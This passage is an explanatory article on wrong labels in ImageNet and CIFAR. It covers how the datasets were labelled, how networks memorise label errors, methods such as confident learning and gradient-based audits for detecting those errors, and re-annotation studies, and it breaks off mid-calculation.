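# Wrong labels in ImageNet and CIFAR, and what they do to memorisation and test accuracy

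## How ImageNet and CIFAR were labelled, and the ways a label can be at fault

ImageNet and CIFAR are collections of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. Researchers use them to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. They also use them to study how neural networks learn in general, because both are public and familiar, and CIFAR is small enough to train on many times.

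Some of the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR are wrong. Others are right but leave out most of what is in the picture, and some require a choice between two classes that nobody can tell apart. Whether such labels prevent a network from fitting all of its training data depends on the kind of fault, and the kinds of fault come from how people made the labels.

### The two collections

In most papers, "ImageNet" means ImageNet-1k, a set of 1,000 classes that the organisers of a yearly competition settled on in 2012. Their paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes vary widely in how specific they are. They include 120 breeds of dog, as well as valleys, tools and the iPod.

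The division into three sets is standard practice. A network learns from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and keeps the test set for the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new pictures. ImageNet's test labels are not public, so researchers usually evaluate on the validation set instead, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. An ImageNet "test accuracy" is therefore nearly always an accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Each class has only 50 of these images, so a single bad label can shift that class's score by two percentage points.

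Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made two versions of CIFAR from the same source. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each version has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) with 6,000 images each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, in 20 groups of related classes, with 600 images per class. Neither version has an official validation set.

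### How ImageNet got its labels

The organisers took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree. For each class, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. To find more images, they also added words from the parent class (for "whippet", also "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each image's proposed label was the class whose query had returned it.

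People were involved only afterwards, to filter the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and picked out the images that contained an object of that class. They were told to accept an image regardless of clutter, the number of objects, or anything blocking the view. Several workers voted on each image, and the agreement required varied with the class. For example, an image for the class "Burmese cat" might need five voters, and one for "cat" far fewer.

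ImageNet's organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors (99.7% of labels correct). The newest full re-annotation of the validation set, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. Much of that gap probably arises because a person who looks at one image and one proposed class can confirm that the class is plausible, but will miss that another of the thousand fits better.

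In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how leading the labelling question is. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and used the top guesses of ten classifiers as other candidate labels. Then they asked new workers the original question about one label at a time: "Does this image contain one of these?" For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw only one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it. The confusion shrank a good deal when new workers were shown the likely labels side by side and asked to choose. Some of the trouble came from workers' lack of expertise (few people can tell apart ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds), but much of it came from the form of the task, because when workers would have accepted several labels, the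 search engine's results in effect determined which one the image got.

The organisers gathered the validation and test images up to three years after the training images. They followed the same steps, but the resulting images do not quite match the training images. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires.

### How CIFAR got its labels

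CIFAR was drawn from a cruder collection, Tiny Images. *80 million tiny images* describes how Torralba, Fergus and Freeman sent some 75,000 English nouns to seven search engines over eight months and shrank the resulting images to 32 by 32 pixels. They checked 3,526 of the images by hand and found that, beyond the first hundred results for a word, only about 44% showed what the word named. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts an audit of the offensive words among the dataset's labels, after which its creators withdrew it, but CIFAR remains in use.

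Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton paid students to clean a small part of this collection. Each student took one class, looked through the images found by searching for its name and for narrower terms (for "ship", also "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate"), and removed those that did not belong. ImageNet also had people check search results, but the CIFAR labels were checked more carefully. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and the researchers checked every label themselves. The instruction sheet told students that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and that they should reject any picture with two roughly equally prominent objects. Pictures with several valid labels should therefore be much rarer in CIFAR-10 than in ImageNet. The ten classes were also designed to be distinct, and Krizhevsky calls them completely mutually exclusive.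 For example, neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks.

Even careful labellers were limited by the small size of the pictures. Torralba and colleagues asked six people to sort colour photographs into 15 types of scene. At 32 by 32 pixels they got more than 80% right, only 7% below their score at full resolution. In another test, people looking for cars in tiny images missed about a tenth of the cars. So people can recognise most pictures at this size, but not all. CIFAR-100 requires finer distinctions at the same resolution. "Girl" and "woman" are separate classes, as are "maple" and "oak", and the students probably could not always tell them apart.

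The researchers also removed duplicates by comparing pixels, but missed some. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later judged that about 800 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 were near-duplicates of training images, and that most of these were harmless.

### The kinds of fault

The most obvious fault is a label for something that is not in the image. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "pier" in which the only structure is a suspension bridge. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Such mistakes are understandable if the worker could not see the whole class list. A worker who was shown a bus and the words "passenger car", and did not know that "school bus" was also an option, had every reason to say yes.

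Other wrong labels take an expert to spot. Volkov and colleagues corrected a "Saharan horned viper" to a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Wild animals make up more than a quarter of ImageNet's classes, and many of their labels are wrong. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists checked all 269 of these classes and found some in which over 90% of the labels were wrong. "Black-footed ferret" is one of the worst classes. Kisel and colleagues, also with an expert's help, found only one black-footed ferret among its 50 validation images, and most of the others are domestic ferrets.

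A label can also be correct but inadequate. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that shows a mouse on a crowded desk with objects from at least eleven other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, its space bar, a monitor, a printer, an iPod and the desk itself. A classifier that answers "desk" is also right, but is marked wrong. The official label doesn't always name the main object, either. Tsipras and colleagues found that when an image held several objects, workers picked a different one as the main object nearly a third of the time. In a typical case, a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet is labelled "pickelhaube" (the helmet), though most people would have named the uniform.

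Some images don't belong in any of ImageNet's thousand classes. Kisel and colleagues found voles and tayras (South American relatives of the weasel) among the pictures of weasels, minks and polecats, and ImageNet has no class for either animal. The labels on such images count as wrong, but choosing a different class cannot correct them.

The list of classes is also at fault, because some classes overlap. The organisers made sure that no class was an ancestor of another in WordNet's tree and assumed this would prevent overlap, but the tree is a poor guide to what photographs look like. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the words interchangeably, and Tsipras and colleagues found overlaps even in the Wikipedia links that workers saw for the pair. "Sunglass" was supposed to mean a lens for starting fires, but the workers evidently read it differently, and the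 class filled up with sunglasses, which already had their own class. In other pairs, one object is part of the other, as a car wheel is part of a sports car. Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes with problems of this sort.

Two classes can share a name without overlapping. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, but the shared name is a problem only for models that use class names, not for a network that learns from the pictures alone. The two "maillot" classes are harder to separate. WordNet defines one as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a woman's one-piece bathing suit, and workers had trouble telling them apart.

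Finally, an image may not show enough to determine the correct label. An expert who reviewed the "mink" validation images for Kisel and colleagues set aside 30% of them as ambiguous. In one, something hides the animal's distinguishing features. It is most likely a mink but could be a marten, and the image alone can't confirm whether the label is right.

Each query ran separately, so the same photograph could also be returned for two classes and enter the dataset twice with contradictory labels. This is rare, but it causes a problem for training that the other faults don't.

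### What a network does with a label

For each image, a classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to one. The usual measure of how bad these probabilities are is cross-entropy loss. If the classifier gives the image's label a probability of *p*, the loss on that image is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce the average loss, using a few images at a time and usually making many passes through the training set. Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the classifier's most probable class is the original label.

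The loss is calculated in the same way whether the label is right or wrong. Suppose that one of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 shows a cat but has the label "dog". A network that has learned from thousands of other cats will give "cat" a probability of, say, 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. Its loss on this picture is 4.6, about the same as its total loss on 230 correctly labelled cats. Training therefore keeps adjusting the network to reduce the loss on this picture, and in the end the network may well predict "dog" for it while still predicting "cat" for every other cat. This is called memorisation, because the network can't get that answer from general knowledge of cats and dogs. It has learned something peculiar to this image, and would have predicted "cat" if the researcher had left the image out of training.

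In data augmentation, researchers randomly alter each training image every time the network trains on it, typically by mirroring it or cropping an edge, and leave the label unchanged. The aim is to improve performance on new images. Krizhevsky's early network misclassified 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images without augmentation and 11% with it. Augmentation also makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because the network rarely trains on exactly the same version of a mislabelled image twice. However, cropping can make a correct label wrong. For example, if a photo of a crowded desk is labelled "mouse", a crop that keeps only one corner may leave out the mouse.

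A network can fit some wrong labels without memorising them. ImageNet has no class for kayaks. Its training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes with many kayaks mixed in, and its validation images for "canoe" are all kayaks. A network trained on ImageNet will most likely label a new image of a kayak "canoe", because that is the pattern in the data. The wrong labels in "tiger cat" probably do have to be memorised. Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of its training images are tigers, but ImageNet also has a "tiger" class full of correctly labelled tigers, so the pattern in the data is to label a tiger "tiger".

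Overlapping classes lead to memorisation even when no individual label is clearly wrong. If laptops and notebooks look alike and are equally common, a network using general rules can do no better than give each class a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, on every such picture, and it gets half of them right. To do better on the training set, it has to memorise particular photographs.

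### Natural and synthetic noise

Researchers call errors in labels "noise". Noise is natural if it arose when people or search engines labelled the data, as all the errors described so far did. Experimenters who want to know exactly which labels are wrong can add synthetic noise, for instance by giving a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images randomly chosen wrong labels. This can label a frog as a truck, a mistake no student labeller would have let through. Nothing in the image suggests a truck, so the network can fit that label only by memorising it. Natural errors mostly follow patterns, as the kayaks do, so a finding about random labels may not apply to them.

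*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, a set of new labels for the CIFAR training images from paid Mechanical Turk workers. The workers made real human mistakes, which anyone can find by comparing the new labels with the originals. *LEMoN* (2024), for example, tests a method for detecting label errors on both these mistakes and synthetic ones in the same images. But CIFAR-N's errors differ in kind from CIFAR's own, because the workers chose a class for each image, whereas the students who labelled CIFAR chose images for each class. The comparison also assumes that the original labels are all correct, so if a student accepted an image that didn't belong in the class and a worker later labelled it correctly, the worker's label counts as noise.

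## Finding the labels that are probably wrong

Checking more than a million labels by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have a program flag labels that may be wrong and ask people to check only those. Most such programs start from a trained network and look for images whose label doesn't fit what the network has learned from other images. But a network that trains for long enough learns the wrong labels too, which leaves few mismatches to find. The detection methods differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

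A detector's precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall is the share of wrong labels that it flags. If the detector gives every image a suspicion score, researchers also report the AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which labels are wrong, so most tests use synthetic noise or the human mistakes in CIFAR-N.

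### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe a method that later work often uses as a standard of comparison. It uses the labels and, for every image, class probabilities from a network that did not train on that image. Researchers usually get these probabilities by four-fold cross-validation. They split the training set into four parts, train a network on three, record its predictions for the fourth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the network that classifies it cannot have memorised that label, because it never trained on the picture.

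The method then sets a threshold for how high a probability must be to count as evidence. Each class has its own threshold because networks give higher probabilities to some classes than to others. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over all the images labelled "dog". An image counts as a probable dog if its probability of "dog" is at least that high. If an image meets the threshold for several classes, the method counts it under the most probable one. It doesn't count images that meet no threshold, which excludes many that are unclear or show something outside the class list.

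Suppose a dataset has 100 images labelled "cat", 100 labelled "dog" and 100 labelled "fox", and the thresholds come out at 0.55, 0.80 and 0.40. The fox threshold is low because the network rarely gives a high probability to "fox". Five of the images might look like this:

| Image | Label | Cat | Dog | Fox | Thresholds passed | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 | dog | dog |
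| B | fox | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.11 | dog | dog |
| C | fox | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | none | not counted |
| D | dog | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | fox | fox |
| E | fox | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.42 | cat, fox | cat |

Image A is fine, and image B is an obvious suspect. Confident learning doesn't count image C as a suspect because 0.60 is low for a dog, although a rule that flagged every disagreement between label and top prediction would. It does count image D, even though the top prediction agrees with the label, because 0.50 is a low score for a dog and 0.45 is a high one for a fox.

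The method then counts all 300 images in a table of given labels against probable true classes, called the confident joint:

| Label | Counted as cat | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | After rescaling to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 76 | 4 | 0 | 95, 5, 0 |
| dog | 0 | 72 | 8 | 0, 90, 10 |
| fox | 4 | 12 | 64 | 5, 15, 80 |

In this example, 20 images from each class passed no threshold, so each row adds up to 80. Rescaling brings each row back to 100, which assumes that the uncounted images are mislabelled about as often as the counted ones. The entries where label and probable class differ then add up to 35, so an estimated 35 of the 300 labels (about 12%) are wrong.

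Several methods turn this into a list of images that are probably mislabelled. One flags the 28 images counted under a class other than their label. Another ranks all the images by margin, which is the probability of the label minus the highest probability of any other class, and flags the 35 with the lowest margins. Image B has a margin of 0.11 − 0.85 = −0.74 and would be near the top of that list. Image D has a margin of +0.05 and would probably not be flagged.

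Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main conditions are that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular picture, and that errors in the predicted probabilities are too small to move them across a threshold. In their example, a dog labelled "fox" should get a dog probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the method still catches the mistake if the predicted probability is up to 0.1 too low.

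Real labels don't meet the first condition, because people make more mistakes on odd or unclear pictures. Consistent mistakes are also a problem. A network trained on ImageNet learns to label kayaks "canoe", so its prediction for a kayak will match the wrong label, and confident learning won't flag it.

When Northcutt and colleagues deliberately switched a fifth of the training labels in CIFAR-10, the method found 86% of the switched labels, and 67% of its flags were correct. They didn't know which of ImageNet's own training labels were wrong, so they inspected a random 500 of the flagged images and found a real problem with 58% of them. That figure includes multi-label images and overlapping classes as well as wrong labels. A large count in one cell of the confident joint suggests that people mix up that pair of classes. The largest count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked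 like "missile". Another 539 labelled "tub" looked like "bathtub", and 416 labelled "horned viper" looked like "sidewinder", the same pair of snakes that Volkov and colleagues found confused in the validation set.

False alarms tend to be unusual pictures with correct labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a close-up of one part of an old sewing machine, and an airplane photographed from the pilot's seat, with only the runway and a bit of the nose in view. A network trained mostly on pictures of whole sewing machines and of airplanes from outside gives both correct labels a low probability. Across the ten datasets in that study, people confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as wrong.

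A weak network also produces more false alarms. Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, ran confident learning on the ImageNet validation set with ten different networks. It flagged 13,716 labels with the least accurate network (56% accuracy) and 4,658 with the most accurate (81%). The labels were the same each time, so most of the extra suspects were probably the weaker network's own mistakes. The length of an unchecked list is therefore a poor estimate of the number of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a poor match between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

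### Watching the network train

Other methods use the network's behaviour during training, so they don't need cross-validation. Suppose a picture of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on that picture raises its score for "dog", while training on other, correctly labelled birds raises its score for "bird". The network may eventually fit the wrong label, but "bird" has the higher score for much of training.

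In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure this using the network's raw class scores, before these become probabilities. At each epoch (one pass through the training set), they subtract the highest score for any other class from the score for the image's label. The average of these margins over the epochs is the area under the margin. It is low for images where another class scored higher than the label for many epochs. Averaging is needed because the margin at a single epoch varies too much to separate right labels from wrong ones.

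To decide how low a margin has to be to count as suspicious, the researchers add a fake class to the dataset and move randomly chosen images into it, about one in eleven for CIFAR-10. The fake label is wrong for all of these images and the network can fit it only by memorising, so their margins show what to expect from a mislabelled image. The researchers flag any other image whose average margin is below the 99th percentile of the fake class. They stop training before the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the adjustments), because after that the network starts to memorise difficult images. They then repeat the procedure with a different set of fake labels, to check the images that were in the fake class the first time. Together, the two runs take about as much computing as training one network normally.

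Removing the flagged images works well for random errors and badly for some systematic ones. With random wrong labels on 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. When the wrong labels instead followed a fixed rule, such as mislabelling birds only as dogs, the error fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Under such a rule, the network learns that a bird is labelled "bird" about 60% of the time and "dog" about 40% of the time. A bird labelled "dog" then has a much better margin than an image in the fake class, so it stays above the threshold. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that systematic noise this heavy is uncommon in practice. That may be right for a dataset as a whole, but some individual ImageNet classes come close to it.

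Another clue that a label may be wrong is a forgetting event, when a network stops predicting an image's label after predicting it earlier in training. In one version of the idea, Maini and colleagues train a network on an image, then continue training without it and measure how soon the network stops predicting its label. The network should forget a memorised wrong label quickly, because nothing in the remaining images supports it. A rare but correctly labelled image also has little support from other images, so you probably can't tell the two apart by forgetting alone.

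### Curvature around an image

Another way to find labels that are probably wrong is to measure how the loss changes when the pixels change. If the network has learned to label one cat "dog" while labelling similar cats "cat", a small change to that picture should have a large effect. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure this as curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes around the image. They shift every pixel up or down at random by a tiny amount, calculate the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels before and after, and square the size of the difference. They average this over ten random shifts and all the epochs of training.

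The method needs only one training run, though each measurement adds computation. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training labels changed at random, curvature reached an AUC of 0.974 and confident learning 0.924. With 10% changed, the two were about level, at 0.929 and 0.934. The pattern on CIFAR-100 was similar. Rare images and images with several objects also have high curvature, so it is not specific to wrong labels. Curvature also picks out identical images with contradictory labels, although a blog post, *The worst kind of duplicate*, suggests that a simple search for duplicates would find them too.

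Curvature needs to be averaged over epochs for a different reason than margins do. On CIFAR-100, curvature rose until about epoch 20 and then fell. Once the network predicts an image's label, further training mainly makes that prediction more confident. The label's probability gets so close to one that small changes to the pixels barely move it, so the curvature shrinks even around a memorised mistake.

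### Why fitted labels are hard to find

Simpler measures also stop identifying wrong labels once the network has fitted them. Early in training, a cat labelled "dog" has a far higher loss than other cats, so sorting the images by loss would find it. After the network has fitted the label, the dog probability might be 0.99 and the loss 0.01, about the same as for a correct label. Other measures fail too, because the prediction now agrees with the label, the confidence is high, and the image's gradient is tiny.

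Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a similar rise and fall in a more elaborate measure, the number of different directions in which the images' adjustments to the last layer point. This number grew while the network was memorising wrong labels and shrank once it had fitted them. At the peak, 69% to 96% of the 100 images that contributed most had synthetic wrong labels. Afterwards the contributions of individual images weakened.

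Anyone who controls the training can avoid the problem by saving an early copy of the network or keeping records as it trains. But sometimes only the finished network and its training data are available.

### The label-swap audit

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a test for that situation. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss on an image would change if each of the network's weights changed. The gradient therefore describes how to adjust the weights to reduce that loss. Li and colleagues take the numbers for certain weights in the last four blocks of the network, drop the signs, and divide each number by their total. The result, which they call the gradient allocation, gives each weight's share of the adjustment but not the adjustment's overall size.

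The reason for doing this lies in the formula for the gradient. Let *p* be the probability of the image's label, *f* the raw score for the label, and *f*ₖ and *p*ₖ the scores and probabilities for the other classes. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∇loss = −(1 − *p*) × (∇*f* − Σ *r*ₖ∇*f*ₖ), where *r*ₖ = *p*ₖ / (1 − *p*).

The weights *r*ₖ add up to one, so the second bracket compares the label's score with a weighted average of the other scores. As the model's confidence in the label, *p*, rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the first bracket falls from 0.99 to 0.01, which on its own makes the gradient about a hundred times smaller. But this bracket multiplies every entry in the list by the same amount, so it cancels when the list is divided by its total. Fitting a label therefore shrinks the gradient without erasing its pattern.

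The formula doesn't guarantee that the pattern stays the same throughout training, since the rest of the network changes too. Finding out whether enough of the pattern survives requires experiments.

The pattern depends both on what is in the picture and on which label it has. A cat labelled "dog" combines the internal signals of a cat with the corrections that go with the label "dog", so its allocation doesn't look much like that of a normal dog or a normal cat. If the label is changed to "cat", the two parts match again. The audit tests for this as follows:

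1. Average the allocations of all the images that share a label, to get a typical pattern for each class.
2. For each image, measure how similar its allocation is to the pattern for its own label (leaving the image itself out of the average), and subtract its similarity to the closest other class.
3. Recalculate the image's allocation as if that other class were its label, and work out the same difference for the new label.
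4. Flag the image if the new label gives the higher result.

The test compares an image under only two labels, so it needs no threshold, and the other class is the proposed correction. In the 19 settings where the true classes were known, this correction was right for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%.

Li and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR and other datasets with known wrong labels. After 40 epochs, the networks had fit 99–100% of the wrong labels. The table gives results for one network, ViT-S, on CIFAR-10, as percentages of 5,000 training images. "Disagreement" is the share of images for which the network's prediction differs from the label.

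| Training labels | Truly wrong | Disagreement, 2 epochs | Disagreement, 40 epochs | Audit, 2 epochs | Audit, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-N, mildest | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-N, middle | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Synthetic, 20% | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-N, noisiest | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 28.9 |
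| Synthetic, 60% | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |

After two epochs, counting the images where the model disagreed with the label gave nearly the right number of wrong labels, so a more complex method wasn't needed. After 40 epochs the model disagreed with almost none of the labels, but the audit still flagged 54% to 96% as many images as were mislabelled. Its count was most accurate on synthetic noise, and on the human mistakes in CIFAR-N it was 54% to 73% of the true number.

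At least 93% of the flagged labels in these CIFAR-10 tests were wrong. Because the audit also misses errors, its count is too low and can serve as a rough minimum. Some of the 0.2% flagged among CIFAR-10's original labels may also be real mistakes.

Most of the errors the audit misses are between similar classes. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, it found 54% of the mistakes between different groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. Its total for that dataset was less than half the true number. A second network, ConvNeXt-T, gave lower counts than ViT-S on the human labels. The audit did much worse on text. On one text dataset with about 39% wrong labels, its count ranged from 2% to 47% over five runs. All the image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the figures may not hold for a network trained on CIFAR from scratch.

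Confident learning did about as well as the audit. Averaged over 11 sets of noisy labels, its AUC was 0.969 and the audit's was 0.958, a difference small enough to be chance. Confident learning came closer to the true number of errors (93% of it on average, against 74% for the audit), but its precision was lower, at 0.85 against 0.94. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images and the audit flagged 1.0%.

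The audit did clearly better than confident learning when the wrong labels followed a fixed rule. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels moved to a neighbouring class, the audit's AUC was 0.935 and confident learning's was 0.691. Confident learning trains extra networks, which learn the rule from the data, so their predictions tend to agree with the wrong labels.

The audit is also much faster. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes to train four more networks. Confident learning covered all 50,000 training images in that time, but the audit's running time grows in proportion to the number of images, so it would need a little over two minutes to do the same.

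Someone about to train a network can take the simpler option of saving a copy after a few epochs. On the noisiest CIFAR-N labels, the plain loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.980, higher than the audit's 0.965 after 40 epochs. But an early copy may also disagree with correct labels that it hasn't learned yet. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, disagreement after two epochs was 8.8%, and most of that was probably the network's own error.

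### Whether cleaning pays

Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained again with the same settings. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy cases, by 11.5 points on average. The largest gain was from 48.1% to 94.7%, on CIFAR-10 with 60% synthetic noise. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points either way, so the gain came from removing the flagged images specifically. Cleaning with confident learning worked equally well, though it removed more images.

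The gains on ImageNet's own training labels are far smaller. Northcutt and colleagues removed up to about 10% of the images and report a moderate improvement, which Kertész puts at half a point for ResNet-50, a standard network. Beyer and colleagues also removed about 10%. They trained a strong network on nine-tenths of the data at a time and dropped the images in the remaining tenth whose labels it did not predict. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4% after the usual 90 epochs. Pleiss and colleagues flagged under 3% of the images, and the error rose slightly, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

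Much of the difference comes from the amount and kind of noise. Li and colleagues' average includes datasets in which more than half of the labels were random. Their gains were also small in milder settings. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10, cleaning added 1.7 points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and 0.4 points when about 5% were. ImageNet's wrong labels are also harder to remove cleanly. Of the flagged images that Northcutt and colleagues inspected, 42% were labelled correctly, and others had several valid labels, including the one given. Deleting such images throws away useful training data, while consistent mistakes, like the kayaks, mostly stay in the dataset.

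Faults in the test labels could hide some of the benefit of cleaning. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images have more than one correct label and another 12% have wrong labels, so a network can improve without its score rising. But these faults can't be the main reason the measured gain is small, because Beyer and colleagues found an equally small gain after 90 epochs when they measured accuracy against their own re-annotated labels.

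The length of training matters more. Beyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with much longer training, and the results for ResNet-50 (in per cent) were:

| Epochs | Original accuracy, all images | Original accuracy, cleaned | Corrected accuracy, all images | Corrected accuracy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| 270 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| 900 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 83.3 |

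After 900 epochs, the gain from cleaning was 1.5 points on the original labels and 1.7 on the corrected ones. Cleaning probably helps less after 90 epochs because the network has not yet fitted many of the wrong labels, so they do little harm. Li and colleagues deliberately trained for long enough to fit nearly all of them. The figure of half a point or less therefore applies to standard training schedules and understates the benefit of cleaning when training runs much longer.

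Removing too many suspect images lowers accuracy. In early trials, Kertész removed 5% to 15% of ImageNet's training images and lost 0.5 to 2.5 points of accuracy, probably because even a badly labelled picture helps a network learn useful visual features. Kertész finally changed the labels of 8.6% of the images and removed only 3.7%. Three small networks gained 0.4 to 2.4 points, but on a validation set that Kertész had cleaned with similar methods, so some of the gain may only reflect agreement between the two clean-ups. Pleiss and colleagues tested an older method that discarded 27% of CIFAR-100, and the error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%.

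Multi-label images can stay in the training set. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a high probability for "desk" no longer forces down the probability for "mouse". With both this loss and cleaning, ResNet-50 reached 78.5% accuracy after 900 epochs, 2.6 points more than after the same number of epochs with neither change.

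## How many labels are wrong: the re-annotation studies and why their counts differ

Software can flag labels that may be wrong, but people have to look at the images to count the errors. Several groups have done this for some or all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and their estimates of the error rate range from about 2% to 20%. Some of this variation comes from mistakes by the new annotators, but more comes from how the researchers picked the images to check, how many alternative classes they offered, and whether they counted an incomplete label as an error.

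### Checking only the flagged images

In a 2021 study of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to choose which images to check. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged image independently. The workers saw, in random order, typical examples of the class in the original label and of the class that the network rated most likely. They could answer that the image showed one class, the other, both or neither. The researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

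By that rule, 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test labels, 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test labels and 5.83% of the ImageNet validation labels are errors. The rule is broad, though. If most workers answered "both", the original label is right but incomplete, and it still counts as an error. So does an image on which the workers split with no majority. The answers break down as follows:

| Workers' answer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
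|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 221 | 1,650 | 2,524 |
| The other class | 18 | 318 | 1,428 |
| Neither | 4 | 37 | 293 |
| Both | 0 | 20 | 597 |
| No majority | 32 | 210 | 598 |
| All flagged images | 275 | 2,235 | 5,440 |

Only the rows "the other class" and "neither" mean that the label is wrong. They add up to 22 images in CIFAR-10 (0.22%), 355 in CIFAR-100 (3.6%) and 1,721 in ImageNet (3.4%). More than half of the 54 "errors" in CIFAR-10 are pictures on which five people could not agree, probably because many are hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels.

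The workers spent about five seconds on each image and sometimes accepted a wrong correction. One ImageNet picture is labelled "tick". The network suggested "scorpion" and the workers agreed, but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. Mistakes like this make the corrected label wrong but don't change the count of wrong labels, since the original label was also wrong.

### What the "20%" includes

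The workers saw only images that confident learning had flagged. To find out what it had missed, the three researchers and an experienced data labeller reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images themselves: one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. They did not know which images were flagged. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds per image. At least two of them reviewed each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed until they agreed.

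They found a fault in 16% of the unflagged images. Unflagged images make up 89.1% of the validation set, so these faults affect about 14% of all images. Adding the 6% that the workers had confirmed, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the error rate was "closer to 20%". *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as the rate of simple label errors, but the 20% also includes images whose original label is correct.

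The reviewers' answers make it possible to separate the two. They judged the label wrong (the other class was right, or neither was) for 28.3% of the flagged images and 6.9% of the unflagged ones. They judged both classes right for 13.1% and 9.1%. Weighting by the size of each group gives:

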